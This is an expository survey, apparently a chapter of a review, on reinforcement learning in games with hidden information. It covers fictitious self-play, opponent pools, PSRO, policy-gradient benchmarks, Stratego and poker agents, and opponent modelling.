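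Imitation also weights past policies correctly. Suppose an agent has played half its games with each of two policies. Through its own choices, the first policy reached a certain state in 90% of games and always bet there, while the second reached it in 10% and always folded. An agent that picked one of the two policies at random before each game would bet 90% of the time in that state, not 50%. The memory holds nine bets for every fold, so the network learns the right proportion without correction.

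The first memory, a window of recent games, could still mislead the DQN if the opponent changed quickly. NFSP doesn't correct the stale data. Instead, its agents play their average policy in most games, and this policy changes slowly because it averages over a long history. The window therefore describes the opponent more accurately as training goes on.

At the start of each game, an agent plays its best response with probability η and its average policy otherwise. In the Leduc poker experiments, η was 0.1. If η were zero, the second memory would stay empty because the agent would never play its best response. Mixing also lets the other player see where the average is heading. Suppose an opponent's average is an even mix of rock, paper and scissors, but its current best response is paper. With η = 0.1, it plays paper 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each. The learner can start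 to favour scissors long before the average has moved much.

### NFSP and DQN in Leduc poker

In Leduc poker, Heinrich and Silver gave the first memory room for 200,000 entries and the second room for 2 million, and NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06. They then changed one part of NFSP at a time.

| Change to NFSP | Result |
|---|---|
| Sliding window instead of a reservoir for the agent's own best responses | Diverged |
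| η = 0.5 instead of 0.1 | Stopped improving early |
| Reservoir that favours recent entries | Noisy results |

The divergence with a sliding window fits the rock-paper-scissors calculation, in which the average over a fixed window never settles.

DQN may fail in poker because of the data it learns from, or because it plays a deterministic policy, which is a handicap whatever the data. To help separate these explanations, Heinrich and Silver trained an extra network to imitate the DQN agent's past actions, without letting it affect play. This gave them DQN's average policy, which can randomise. They tried twelve settings, combining three learning rates, two exploration rates and two kinds of replay buffer (a sliding window and a reservoir), each holding 2 million transitions. Even in the best setting, which used the sliding window, DQN's own policy was highly exploitable and its average policy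 didn't approach equilibrium.

The inability to randomise is only part of DQN's problem in Leduc. Heinrich and Silver blame the rest on the training data. Apart from some exploration, DQN agents play only their latest greedy policies, so their games are highly correlated and cover a narrow range of situations. NFSP's policies change slowly, which gives smoother data. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of narrow data from that of stale data, since playing the average policy helps with both.

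NFSP still needs its DQN to keep up with the opponent. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) consider this its main weakness in *Monte Carlo Neural Fictitious Self-Play*. In matching pennies, a game with two moves, ordinary fictitious play converged within 200 iterations, while NFSP took more than 3,000. On a 4×4 Othello board, NFSP failed to approach equilibrium, but a version that replaced DQN with Monte Carlo tree search did approach it. However, tree search uses the rules of the game to simulate future moves, which is a big advantage in Othello because nothing is hidden. The improvement may therefore come more from the search than from fresher data.

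### Storing opponents instead of transitions

A replay buffer stores what an old opponent did, while an opponent pool stores a frozen copy of the opponent's policy. Before each new game, the algorithm draws a copy from the pool for the learner to play against.

A stored opponent policy can reply to anything the learner tries now, whereas a stored transition contains only one reply to one action. The stored policy also plays each game from the first move, so in poker it bets with strong and weak hands in the right proportions for that opponent, and the learner doesn't need importance weights. PPO can use a pool of stored policies as easily as DQN can, because the learner plays every game with its current policy. The mix of opponents changes only when the algorithm adds a copy to the pool or changes how often it samples each one. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent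 Control* (2026) calls this "piecewise stationary".

The drawback is that the learner has to play all these games and needs a copy of the opponent's policy to do so. In self-play, the copy is a saved file. For a human opponent, it would have to be a model, which would imitate the person imperfectly.

A learner with a pool of past copies must also choose how often to play each one. Equal weights are closest to fictitious play, but *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that the learner then wastes many games on much weaker opponents. Favouring recent copies may instead make the learner overfit to a narrow style. In *ShuttleArena* (2026), a simulated badminton game, agents that mostly faced recent copies tended to stop improving after about 3 million steps, possibly for this reason. The researchers then brought back more of the older copies.

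Prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP), which AlphaStar used in its league, favours opponents that still beat the learner. In the version that Tang and colleagues used, the probability of drawing opponent i from a pool of K is

$$p_i=0.9\,\frac{f_i}{\sum_j f_j}+\frac{0.1}{K}$$

where fᵢ is the learner's recent failure rate against that opponent. If the learner fails against four past opponents 5%, 5%, 10% and 60% of the time, it meets the last one in 70% of its games, instead of 25% with equal weights. The second term ensures that it still meets the others occasionally, so that it can notice if it starts losing to them again.

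### Policy-space response oracles

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the method that Lanctot and colleagues introduced, calculates the weights from the results between the stored policies. Starting with one random policy per player, it repeats four steps:

1. Play the stored policies against each other and record the average results in a payoff table.
2. Treat the table as a small game and solve it, for instance for a Nash equilibrium. The solution gives each stored policy a probability.
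3. For each player, train a new policy against opponents drawn with these probabilities. The opponents stay fixed during this step, so any single-agent method will do.
4. Add the new policies to the pools.

Suppose PSRO starts with only rock in rock-paper-scissors. The best response is paper. The equilibrium of the game with just rock and paper is to play paper, so the next response is scissors. If PSRO had weighted rock and paper equally instead, the best response would have been paper again. With all three actions, the equilibrium is an even mix, and PSRO is finished after training two policies. Fictitious play reaches its mixture by adding the same responses repeatedly, while PSRO computes its mixture from the payoff table.

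In larger games PSRO may need a huge number of policies, in the worst case every strategy in the game. It also chooses one stored policy for a whole game, while NFSP's average policy mixes actions in each information state. Lanctot and colleagues believe this difference in mixing is why PSRO ended up more exploitable than NFSP in Leduc poker. PSRO improved faster at first, possibly because it weights its stored policies better than fictitious play, which weights them equally.

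### The cost of PSRO

PSRO trains a new best response for each player in every iteration. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) allowed 10,000 games per response in Leduc poker, so 100 iterations for two players took 2 million games.

Filling in the payoff table can cost even more. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Free PSRO*, calculate that when each of N players has M policies, and each combination plays K games, the latest iteration adds

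$$\big(M^N-(M-1)^N\big)K$$

games. With two players and K = 1,000, this is 19,000 games in the tenth iteration and 199,000 in the hundredth. With four players, the tenth iteration alone takes 3.4 million.

Liu and colleagues avoid these extra games by estimating the results from the games played in training. They also limit the number of stored policies, so that the learner gets enough practice against each one. This made the resulting strategies less exploitable than those of other methods that skip the table, which suggests that a pool can be too large. To choose which policy to delete, their algorithm groups the policies by which ones beat which, and removes the weakest from the lowest group. Deleting the policy with the worst average result would be risky, because a policy that usually loses may be the only one that beats a strong opponent.

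Bighashdel and colleagues tried to reduce the number of games needed for training by reusing stored transitions. They recorded one set of games between the current mixtures of policies and trained both players' responses on it. This worked almost as well as PSRO in Kuhn poker, but in Leduc poker exploitability stopped falling at a higher level than with PSRO. The data came from games against current opponents, so they weren't stale, but the players had rarely tried moves outside their existing strategies, and a recorded game can't show how the opponent would have answered a different move.

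Their best remedy was to let the policy in training choose each player's action half the time while they recorded games. This brought exploitability close to PSRO's with half as many training games. They also prove that such exploration adds at most 2Rδ to the distance from equilibrium, where δ is the share of exploratory actions and R is the range of payoffs. At δ = 0.5 this bound equals R, which the distance can never exceed, so the proof guarantees nothing for the setting that worked best.

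### When a pool is worth the extra games

In direct comparisons, training against a pool of past opponents doesn't always beat self-play against the latest policy. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, trained PPO on 320,000 games of a four-player card game. Against three copies of the best scripted opponent, where an equal player would win 25% of games, the learner won 43.5% after training against its latest policy and 40.6% after training against old copies. Patwa suggests that training against the pool used up part of a short training run on mistakes the learner could already punish. Each result comes from a single training run, and win rates against scripted players don't measure how exploitable a policy is.

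The drone experiment is more surprising because Tang and colleagues had shown that self-play against the latest opponent caused forgetting. With the same amount of training data, this scheme still had better average results than PFSP and a pool with equal weights, for both pursuers and evaders, against opponents from all three schemes. A policy can therefore get worse against one old opponent and still be the strongest overall, although the ranking is uncertain because each scheme was run only twice.

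Pools of past opponents look better in Footsies, a simple fighting game in which attacks and movements counter each other much as in rock-paper-scissors. *FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) found that agents trained with PFSP came out ahead on average in direct matches against two versions of PPO and against EMAgnet. But when the researchers trained challengers to beat each finished policy, PFSP was not significantly less exploitable than PPO. They had tuned all the methods only lightly.

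A pool of opponents also doesn't protect a learner against opponents outside it. Qin and colleagues tested agents throughout training against the two scripted players of Mini-RTS, a small real-time strategy game. These players never change and weren't in the pool. Even a network trained against a pool had notable drops in its win rate against them. The drops were small or absent when the researchers froze each trained network, added a new one for the next opponents, and trained a selector to choose among the networks in each state.

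A pool of past opponents is most useful when strategies beat each other in cycles and training is long enough for the learner to practise against all of them. An easy way to check whether a game has such cycles is to save copies of the policy during ordinary self-play and keep testing the current policy against them. If it starts losing to copies it used to beat, it should play some of its training games against those copies.

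## Which methods do best in card and board games with hidden information?

Plain policy gradient methods such as PPO did best in the largest published comparison. The strongest Stratego agent combines similar training with search. In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker, the strongest agents still solve parts of the game as they play.

### The largest comparison

Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes exact exploitability within two minutes for five games with 6 to 27 million information states. They did so because they objected to both of the usual ways of comparing algorithms, which were tiny games and direct matches. Leduc poker has only 936 information states, so an algorithm can do well by learning precise probabilities for a few situations that keep coming up, whereas in a large game it has to play well in situations it has never encountered. Direct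 matches can mislead because algorithm A may beat B, and B beat C, while C beats A.

In one of these games, Liar's Dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice. The players then take turns making ever higher claims about all four dice until one calls the other a liar. The other four games are versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. (In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board.) A player who tries an occupied space must pick another or, in the "abrupt" versions, loses the turn.

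Rudolph and colleagues tested seven algorithms. Three were standard policy gradient methods: PPO, MMD and PPG, a variant of PPO that gives its value estimates extra training on recent batches. The others were R-NaD, NFSP, PSRO and ESCHER. ESCHER is based on counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the usual way to solve games small enough to store in a table. CFR plays against itself. For each action in each information state, it keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than its policy did. It chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals, and the average of its policies approaches a Nash equilibrium.

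For each algorithm and game, the researchers drew 50 settings at random around the algorithm's default values and ran each one three times for 10 million steps. They then ran each of the best five settings ten more times with new random seeds, so that a lucky run could not decide the result. This took 7,000 runs and over 345,000 processor hours.

PPO, PPG and MMD had the lowest exploitability overall and were roughly equal. NFSP and R-NaD matched or came close to them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO did badly in most games, and ESCHER did badly in all of them. Direct matches between the trained agents gave a similar ranking.

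The table gives the size of each game, the first player's average result when both sides play an equilibrium (1 is a certain win), and PSRO's exploitability in the four board games. An exploitability of 1 means a worst-case opponent wins every game. One in ten PSRO settings had an exploitability at or below the figure in the fourth column.

| Game | Information states | First player's result | PSRO, 10th percentile | PSRO, median |
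|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 15.7 million | 0.02 | – | – |
| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 million | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 million | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 million | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

By comparison, MMD reached an approximate exploitability of 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex.

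PSRO's few successes came in Dark Hex, a game in which the first player can force a win without randomising. Several settings found an equilibrium there with some random seeds but not others. The researchers also tried training each PSRO response on twenty times as many games, but the 10th percentile rose to between 0.88 and 0.97. This may be because longer training for each response leaves time for fewer responses in 10 million steps.

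### Why did NFSP and PSRO do badly?

NFSP may do poorly partly because fictitious play itself converges slowly. Rudolph and colleagues also ran tabular algorithms, which use the full rules of the game and make no learning errors. After 512 iterations, fictitious play was still six to eighteen times as exploitable as basic CFR in three of the four board games. In Abrupt Dark Hex, for example, exploitability was 0.19 for fictitious play and 0.03 for basic CFR, and newer variants of CFR got down to about 0.001. Fictitious play was this slow even with exact best responses, so NFSP, which only approximates them, is unlikely to be fast.

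PPO's advantage over NFSP and PSRO in Rudolph and colleagues' study could also be partly an advantage over DQN, which their versions of NFSP and PSRO used to train best responses. Yu and colleagues largely removed this difference by using PPO as the inner learner in both methods, with the same networks and learning rate as their own method, NashPG. NFSP and PSRO still often converged more slowly than NashPG, and in some games they never caught up with the regularised methods. The table shows NashPG's average payoff per game in direct matches, with standard deviations over five training runs.

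| NashPG's opponent | Liar's Dice (5 dice each) | Texas hold'em | Battleship |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.01 ± 0.04 | 0.11 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.01 |
| NFSP with PPO | 0.12 ± 0.05 | 0.16 ± 0.01 | 0.17 ± 0.02 |
| PSRO with PPO | 0.15 ± 0.05 | 0.15 ± 0.02 | 0.09 ± 0.01 |
| R-NaD | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.10 ± 0.06 | 0.11 ± 0.01 |

MMD, the simplest of these opponents, was the hardest to beat in two of the three games, so DQN can't be the only reason NFSP and PSRO do worse.

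Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have settled the question. Four of their five games are similar, and they tested only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, which have dozens of successors. In preliminary tests, all the algorithms were still improving after 10 million steps, so a slower method might eventually catch up.

### Does averaging help?

Results from Reddi and colleagues seem to suggest the opposite. They trained PPO and PQN, the version of Q-learning without a replay buffer, on 10 million samples each of Kuhn and Leduc poker. Both algorithms tended to oscillate. Putting each one inside NFSP, which averages its past policies, lowered exploitability in both games, though it remained well above zero in Leduc.

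These results are compatible with those of Rudolph and colleagues, because averaging mainly helps when nothing else stops the cycling. In the earlier example of two copies of a learner playing rock-paper-scissors without regularisation, the policy after eight updates had an exploitability of 0.64, while the average of all nine policies up to that point had an exploitability of 0.18. With regularisation (α = 0.5), the last policy and the average both had an exploitability of 0.04.

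Reddi and colleagues appear to have run PPO with no entropy bonus, which leaves it with little to damp the cycles. Rudolph and colleagues used a default entropy coefficient of 0.05, tried values up to eight times higher, and got the best results between 0.05 and 0.2. Seven popular libraries have defaults of 0.01 or less, so someone who tries PPO with default settings could easily conclude that it doesn't work in these games.

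The studies differ in other ways too. Reddi and colleagues used one fixed setting per algorithm instead of searching through 50. Their two poker games have 12 and 936 information states. An average policy is much easier to learn accurately in games of that size than in a game with millions of states. They also compared PPO with and without averaging, while Rudolph and colleagues compared PPO with an NFSP agent built on DQN.

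Averaging can also work well without NFSP. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026), a study of takeover auctions, evaluates PPO and PPG by averaging their later policies, because the last policy keeps cycling around the equilibrium. *Does a Toehold Make a Bidder Bolder?* (2026) does the same for a three-round auction with about 6,655 states. PPG's average reached an exploitability of 0.0007, while NFSP did not converge within the same budget. In a game this small, a researcher can tabulate the network's probabilities and average them exactly. NFSP instead trains a second network to imitate the average, which adds errors and takes time.

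Further tests by Reddi and colleagues don't clearly show whether PPO or PQN is the better learner inside NFSP. PPO-NFSP had the higher average result in three of six other games. The opponent was an earlier PPO-NFSP agent, which may have suited one learner better than the other. Both learners gained an advantage in draw poker, stud poker and Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, but not in Goofspiel, probably because good play there requires randomising. In Texas hold'em, both usually lost to ReBeL, an agent that uses the rules to search ahead, even though they had trained on twice as many samples.

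Neither study isolates the effect of replay. In Rudolph and colleagues' study, NFSP differed from PPO not only in its replay buffer but also in how it chose actions, which opponents it faced and whether it averaged its policies. Reddi and colleagues used PPO and PQN, neither of which learns from a buffer of old transitions, so their comparison can't show whether a buffer helps or hurts. The R-NaD experiment described earlier is more direct evidence because it added a buffer to an otherwise unchanged algorithm.

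### Reducing the noise in PPO

Fan and Farina point out that PPO's advantage estimates in these games contain noise from the players' later random choices, even if the critic is perfect. Suppose one player secretly picks heads or tails, and then a second player picks without seeing the choice. The first player wins 1 if the picks match and loses 1 otherwise. At equilibrium, the first player's choice makes no difference to their average result, so each action has an advantage of zero. But with λ = 1, PPO's estimate of the advantage is the result of the game, which is +1 or −1 at random.

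Their algorithm, VRPO, trains a critic that sees both players' hidden information and estimates the value of each action, Q(s,a), instead of only the value of the state. Each one-step error becomes

$$\delta_t^{+}=r_t+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s_{t+1})\,Q(s_{t+1},a')-Q(s_t,a_t)$$

If the critic is exact, this error is zero whichever actions the players pick, because Q(s,a) already accounts for the pick. In the example, VRPO would estimate an advantage of zero. An inaccurate critic adds its own errors, so the method replaces one source of error with another.

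Fan and Farina tested VRPO on three games from the benchmark: Liar's Dice, Abrupt Dark Hex and Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. Its exploitability was more than 15% lower than that of tuned versions of PPO, PPG, MMD and MAPPO, and it used about 5% more computation. VRPO still trains its policy only on new games, so the improvement came from making better use of the same kind of data.

VRPO also did well in no-limit hold'em, where earlier end-to-end learners needed a restricted set of bet sizes. It played a million hands against the 2022 version of Slumbot, a strong CFR-based program, and won 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand, and a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths per hand. According to *PokerSkill* (2026), GTO Wizard's agent beats Slumbot by 194 ± 41 thousandths, but it combines CFR with search during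 play, as did the first programs to beat professionals at this game. VRPO does no search, so the gap doesn't show that CFR is the better way to train.

### Stratego

The search methods used in poker depend on the number of possible hidden hands being small, and hold'em has only 1,326. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag, with more than 10³³ possible arrangements. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presented Ataraxos, the first agent to beat the best human players at Stratego.

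The previous best agent was DeepNash, which DeepMind trained with R-NaD in 2022. It won 42 of 50 games on an online platform, but Sokota and colleagues argue that this overstated its strength because most top players had left the platform and its opponents didn't know they were playing a fixed program whose weaknesses they could look for. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and its losses included games against most of the highest-ranked players it met. DeepNash and Ataraxos have not played each other because, according to DeepMind, DeepNash's code no longer works.

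Ataraxos learns by self-play, using games just played by its current policy or one very close to it. A setup network arranges the pieces and a move network moves them. Both have a penalty that keeps their choices random enough, as in MMD. Training starts with a strong penalty and large updates, and both shrink together. Sokota and colleagues found that this kept learning stable without importance weights over whole games or an average of past policies. When they weakened the penalty too quickly, the agent improved fast at first, but then its play became too predictable, it stopped learning, and it was often easy to exploit.

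Sokota and colleagues did benefit from a simpler kind of averaging, a running average of the network's weights. It played at least as well as the latest weights, and its strength varied less between training runs. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) found that a running average played better than the latest weights in a real-time strategy game. Unlike NFSP's average, a running average of weights needs no second training process.

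Ataraxos chooses each move by search:

1. A belief network, trained on self-play games, guesses the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. The agent samples many such guesses.
2. For each candidate move, the agent plays on for up to 40 moves from the sampled positions, with its own move network playing both sides. The network then estimates who is winning.
3. The agent averages these estimates for each candidate and uses them to make one MMD update to its policy for the current position. It draws its move from the result.

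The table shows how much each part of the search contributes, measured in Elo, a rating scale on which a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%.

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo |
|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2095 |
| Full search | 2218 |
| Search with beliefs that assume random play | 2148 |
| Search without the penalty for leaving the move network's policy | 1733 |

The last result shows that searching with an inaccurate opponent model can be worse than not searching. Without the penalty, the search tends to pick whatever works best against the agent's own move network, which serves as its model of the opponent. Real opponents play differently, so the agent ends up far weaker than with no search.

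Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew the agent would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and use it repeatedly. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship.

Results in Barrage Stratego, a smaller version of the game, give some idea of how much of the agent's strength comes from search, which the full-game results don't show. The trained network played Barrage without search against three of the four top-ranked players and won all three 50-game series, though it beat Niemeijer, the top-ranked player, by only 26 wins to 21. With search, it beat him 31 to 14, even though he had already learned about its style.

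Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 and took 163 million games. Training DeepNash took about 5.5 billion games and, by Sokota and colleagues' estimate, cost $3 million to $4.5 million. Ataraxos also had a faster simulator, newer hardware and a different network, so these figures don't isolate the effect of using MMD-style training instead of R-NaD. In addition, Ataraxos trained only on moves that seemed much better or worse than average, which made each round of training about 2.5 times faster and improved the final result.

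The same approach works in dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. Without search, the trained network beat PerfectDou, the previous best program, by 0.152 points per deal, and adding search raised the margin to 0.199. Fan and Farina report the same 0.152 for VRPO, and Fan worked on both projects, so the two networks are probably the same.

### Low exploitability and high winnings

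A policy's exploitability may be a poor guide to how much it wins from a weak opponent. In the earlier poker example, half of the opponent's hands beat the learner's. The opponent bets 1 chip into a pot of 2 with all of these strong hands and some of its weak ones. Suppose the hand ends if the opponent doesn't bet.

At equilibrium, the opponent bluffs with a third of its weak hands, so the learner gains nothing by preferring to call or to fold. The learner calls two thirds of the bets, so the opponent gains nothing by bluffing more or less. If the opponent bluffs with a fraction b of its weak hands and the learner calls a fraction c of the bets, the learner's average result is

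$$\tfrac12\big[-c+2(1-b)+3bc\big]$$

chips per hand, counting the pot as a prize. The table compares three policies.

| Learner's policy | Opponent bluffs 10% | Opponent bluffs 50% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call two thirds of bets (equilibrium) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Always fold | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always call | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The equilibrium policy earns the same whether the opponent bluffs too little, too much or the right amount, but it does profit from some other mistakes. If the opponent fails to bet a strong hand, for example, the learner saves two thirds of a chip on average.

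In complicated games, people make many mistakes of this second kind, which may be why agents trained in self-play win so much without adapting. Rudolph and colleagues observe that low exploitability usually leads to reliable wins in practice. Ataraxos took 85% of the points against Niemeijer, counting a draw as half a point, although its search assumes that the opponent plays the same way it does. But Stratego is too large for anyone to compute Ataraxos's exploitability, so a better-prepared opponent might still find a weakness.

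Which of two agents ranks higher can also depend on which of these goals a researcher measures, as in the earlier Goofspiel experiment. An agent that wins more from Slumbot isn't necessarily harder to exploit.

Whether exploiting a changing opponent earns more than playing the equilibrium policy depends on how quickly the learner adapts. A learner that always folds earns 0.23 chips per hand more than the equilibrium policy while the opponent bluffs 10% of the time, and 0.17 less once the opponent bluffs 50% of the time. With the 10,000-hand buffer from the earlier example, the learner keeps folding for about 5,800 hands after the switch, which loses it about 970 chips relative to the equilibrium policy. It comes out ahead overall only if it played at least 4,100 hands before the switch. With a 1,000-hand buffer, about 410 hands would be enough, although its estimates would be noisier.

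## How can an agent infer its opponent's strategy during a match?

In the earlier poker example, the learner with a replay buffer adapts slowly because its knowledge of the opponent is in its network weights, which change only through training. An agent can adapt much faster if it trains against many kinds of opponent, slowly learning a good response to each, and then updates only an estimate of its current opponent during a match. The agent updates this estimate with every move and feeds it to the network as an input, so its response can change while the weights stay fixed.

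Suppose a poker agent's opponent bluffs with either 10% or 50% of its weak hands. The agent initially assigns equal probability to these two strategies and has learned the right response to each. As before, half of the opponent's hands are strong and it always bets them, so the rare bluffer bets in 55% of hands and the frequent bluffer in 75%. By Bayes' rule, each bet multiplies the odds in favour of the frequent bluffer by 0.75/0.55 ≈ 1.36, and each hand without a bet multiplies them by 0.25/0.45 ≈ 0.56. If the opponent is the frequent bluffer, the odds reach 20 to 1 after about 35 hands on average. An agent that calls every bet needs only about 12 hands, because it sees whether each bet was a bluff.

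The agent is this fast because it only has to distinguish two candidate strategies and already has a response to each. In a real game, it has to learn which behavior reveals its opponent's strategy, and it may meet an opponent unlike any it trained against.

### Adding an opponent network to DQN

An early design of this kind is DRON, which He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built by adding an opponent network to DQN. One part of DRON processes the state of the game, and the other processes features of the opponent's play, such as how often it has approached the agent or stood still. In the simpler variant, the last layers receive both results side by side. The other variant is a mixture of experts, in which several networks each estimate the action values and the opponent features decide how much each estimate counts:

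$$Q(s,a)=\sum_i w_i(o)\,Q_i(s,a)$$

Here o stands for the opponent features, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Each expert can specialise in one kind of opponent, so only the weights need to change when the opponent changes.

DRON still learns from a replay buffer, but it stores each transition with a description of the opponent who produced it. These descriptions resemble the fingerprints that Foerster and colleagues used, except that they are based on the opponent's behaviour instead of the transition's age, so an opponent that returns to an old strategy gets a similar description again.

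He et al. tested DRON on a version of Littman's soccer game against a scripted player that chose an attacking or defensive mode at random for each game. The table shows the average score per game, where a win counts as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1.

| Agent | Against attacking mode | Against defensive mode |
|---|---|---|
| DQN trained only against that mode | 0.897 | 0.504 |
| DQN trained against both | 0.811 | 0.498 |
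| DRON, simple variant | 0.875 | 0.493 |
| DRON, mixture of experts | 0.870 | 0.486 |

Training against both modes lowered DQN's score against the attacker by 0.086 points per game, and DRON avoided about 70% of that loss. Against the defender, there was almost no room for improvement.

A second test used records of people playing quiz bowl, where players can interrupt a question to answer it. A right answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 5. The agent had to decide when to buzz, given the other player's average buzzing point, error rate and number of questions answered. Its average reward was 1.29 with the mixture of experts, 1.04 with the simple variant and 0.95 with plain DQN. The difference was largest against players who waited until the last quarter of the question to buzz. DQN lost an average of 1.01 points against them because it had adapted to the more common early buzzers,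 while the mixture of experts gained 0.56. However, these opponents were recordings, so they could not react to the agent.

He and colleagues also trained the opponent network to predict the other player's next action. In quiz bowl, this raised the simple variant's reward from 1.04 to 1.34 but lowered the mixture variant's from 1.29 to 1.00.

### Modelling an opponent the agent can't always see

DRON relies on hand-made features and on observing the opponent. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed both requirements with a method called LIAM. Like the design that Murphy describes, LIAM gives the policy a short vector, or embedding, that summarises the match so far. An encoder network produces the embedding from only the agent's own observations and actions. A second network, needed only during training,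 learns to reconstruct from the embedding what the other agent currently sees and does. The policy learns with A2C, an on-policy method, so this kind of opponent model doesn't depend on DQN or a replay buffer.

The tests covered a communication task, a foraging game in which the agent saw only four cells in each direction, and a chase in which it was the prey. In each, the other agents used one of ten fixed policies, drawn at random for each episode. LIAM's rewards were closer to those of an ideal version, which saw everything the other agents saw and did, than to those of a recurrent policy without an opponent model. That recurrent policy had the same information during play as LIAM, so the improvement came from the extra training task. An agent trained to identify which of the ten policies it faced did nearly as well as LIAM in the communication task, but worse in the other two games, where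 it couldn't tell the policies apart.

One episode of the communication task shows how the estimate can change during play. Each agent had to reach the landmark of its own colour but could see only its partner's colour. By step 7 the embedding wrongly indicated that the agent was blue, and the agent headed towards the blue landmark. It kept sending messages and observing its partner's reactions. After step 10 the embedding correctly indicated red, and the agent changed direction.

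LIAM works only if the other agent's actions affect what the agent using LIAM observes. The researchers measured its rewards against the same ten policies it had trained with, and they left the problem of opponents that deliberately mislead the model for future work.

### Predicting where the opponent is going

In a race for food, an agent may need to predict only its opponent's destination, not its whole policy. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027) adds such predictions to DQN. Two players compete for food on an 11×11 grid with walls, and each sees only the cells within a radius of 2 or 5. One map has five pieces of food close together, and the other has seven scattered behind walls. Both maps are symmetric, so the value of the game to each player is half the food.

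The method has three parts:

1. Label past games. After each game, the algorithm works backwards through the record. If the opponent ate at steps 12 and 20, its goal up to step 12 was the first piece of food, and from step 13 to step 20 it was the second. The algorithm blurs each location slightly so that near misses count as partly right.
2. Predict the goal. A transformer, a network that learns which items in a sequence matter for a prediction, reads up to 50 of the agent's past observations. It outputs a map with the probability that the opponent is heading for each cell.
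3. Choose a move. DQN receives this goal map as an extra layer on top of the walls, the food and the agent's own position.

The labels use the opponent's true position even when the agent couldn't see it, so the agent needs a simulator or a complete record during training, but not during play. Petran and Edelkamp first trained the transformer on stored games between scripted players. Without this step, its early maps were no better than noise, and DQN learned to ignore them and rarely recovered.

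The agents then trained for 30,000 games against one scripted player, which went for the nearest food unless the agent seemed closer to it. Each configuration was trained three times. When the targets added up three steps of real rewards before relying on an estimate, agents with the goal map got 95% of the game's value on the sparse map with short sight and 99.9% with long sight, while plain DQN got 77% and 88%. On the dense map, both kinds of agent got nearly 100%, since an agent that loses one piece of food can quickly reach another.

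With ordinary one-step targets, plain DQN often failed. On the sparse map, one of the three runs with short sight collapsed, and all three with long sight finished at 37% to 46% of the game's value. None of the runs with the goal map collapsed. The opponent followed the same script throughout, so DQN's failures can't be due to a changing opponent. More likely, value estimates spread too slowly from rare rewards, because three-step targets largely prevented the problem.

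Petran and Edelkamp blanked out the goal map after training to test whether the agents used it during play. The table shows the average food collected on the sparse map against the training opponent, where half the food is 3.5 pieces.

| Targets and sight | Plain DQN | With goal map | Goal map blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-step, radius 2 | 2.69 | 3.33 | 2.23 |
| Three-step, radius 5 | 3.09 | 3.50 | 3.02 |
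| One-step, radius 2 (without the collapsed DQN run) | 2.15 | 2.86 | 2.43 |
| One-step, radius 5 | 1.67 | 3.17 | 2.50 |

With three-step targets, blanking the map removed the agents' whole advantage over plain DQN, so they depended on the map during play. With one-step targets, the agents still beat plain DQN when the map was blanked, so the map must also have helped them learn. But the network had not been trained on blanked maps, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information.

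The goal map also summarises 50 past observations that plain DQN doesn't get, so some of its benefit may come from memory rather than from a model of the opponent. Another test supports this by also giving both kinds of agent a map of estimated food and opponent positions. The goal map's advantage then fell from 0.96 pieces to 0.04 with long sight, but only from 0.90 to 0.60 with short sight. Predicting the opponent's goal therefore seems most useful when the agent rarely sees the opponent.

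The benefit also depends on how the opponent chooses its goal. With three-step targets, the agents kept an advantage of 0.31 to 0.52 pieces against a scripted player that committed to randomly chosen food, though the transformer's first round of training had included this player's games. They had almost no advantage against one that raced to the food nearest the agent. That opponent's goal depends mainly on the agent's position, which is information the agent already has.

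### Adapting through attention in poker

In poker, an opponent's habits become visible only over many hands. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) describes an agent, tested in Leduc poker, that keeps a record of up to about 375 hands. A transformer reads one entry for every decision by either player. Each entry contains what the agent could see at the time and how often the opponent had folded, called and raised so far in five kinds of situation. The transformer has one output for the agent's move and another that predicts the opponent's move. During a match, the agent adapts only through this record and the attention the transformer gives to different entries.

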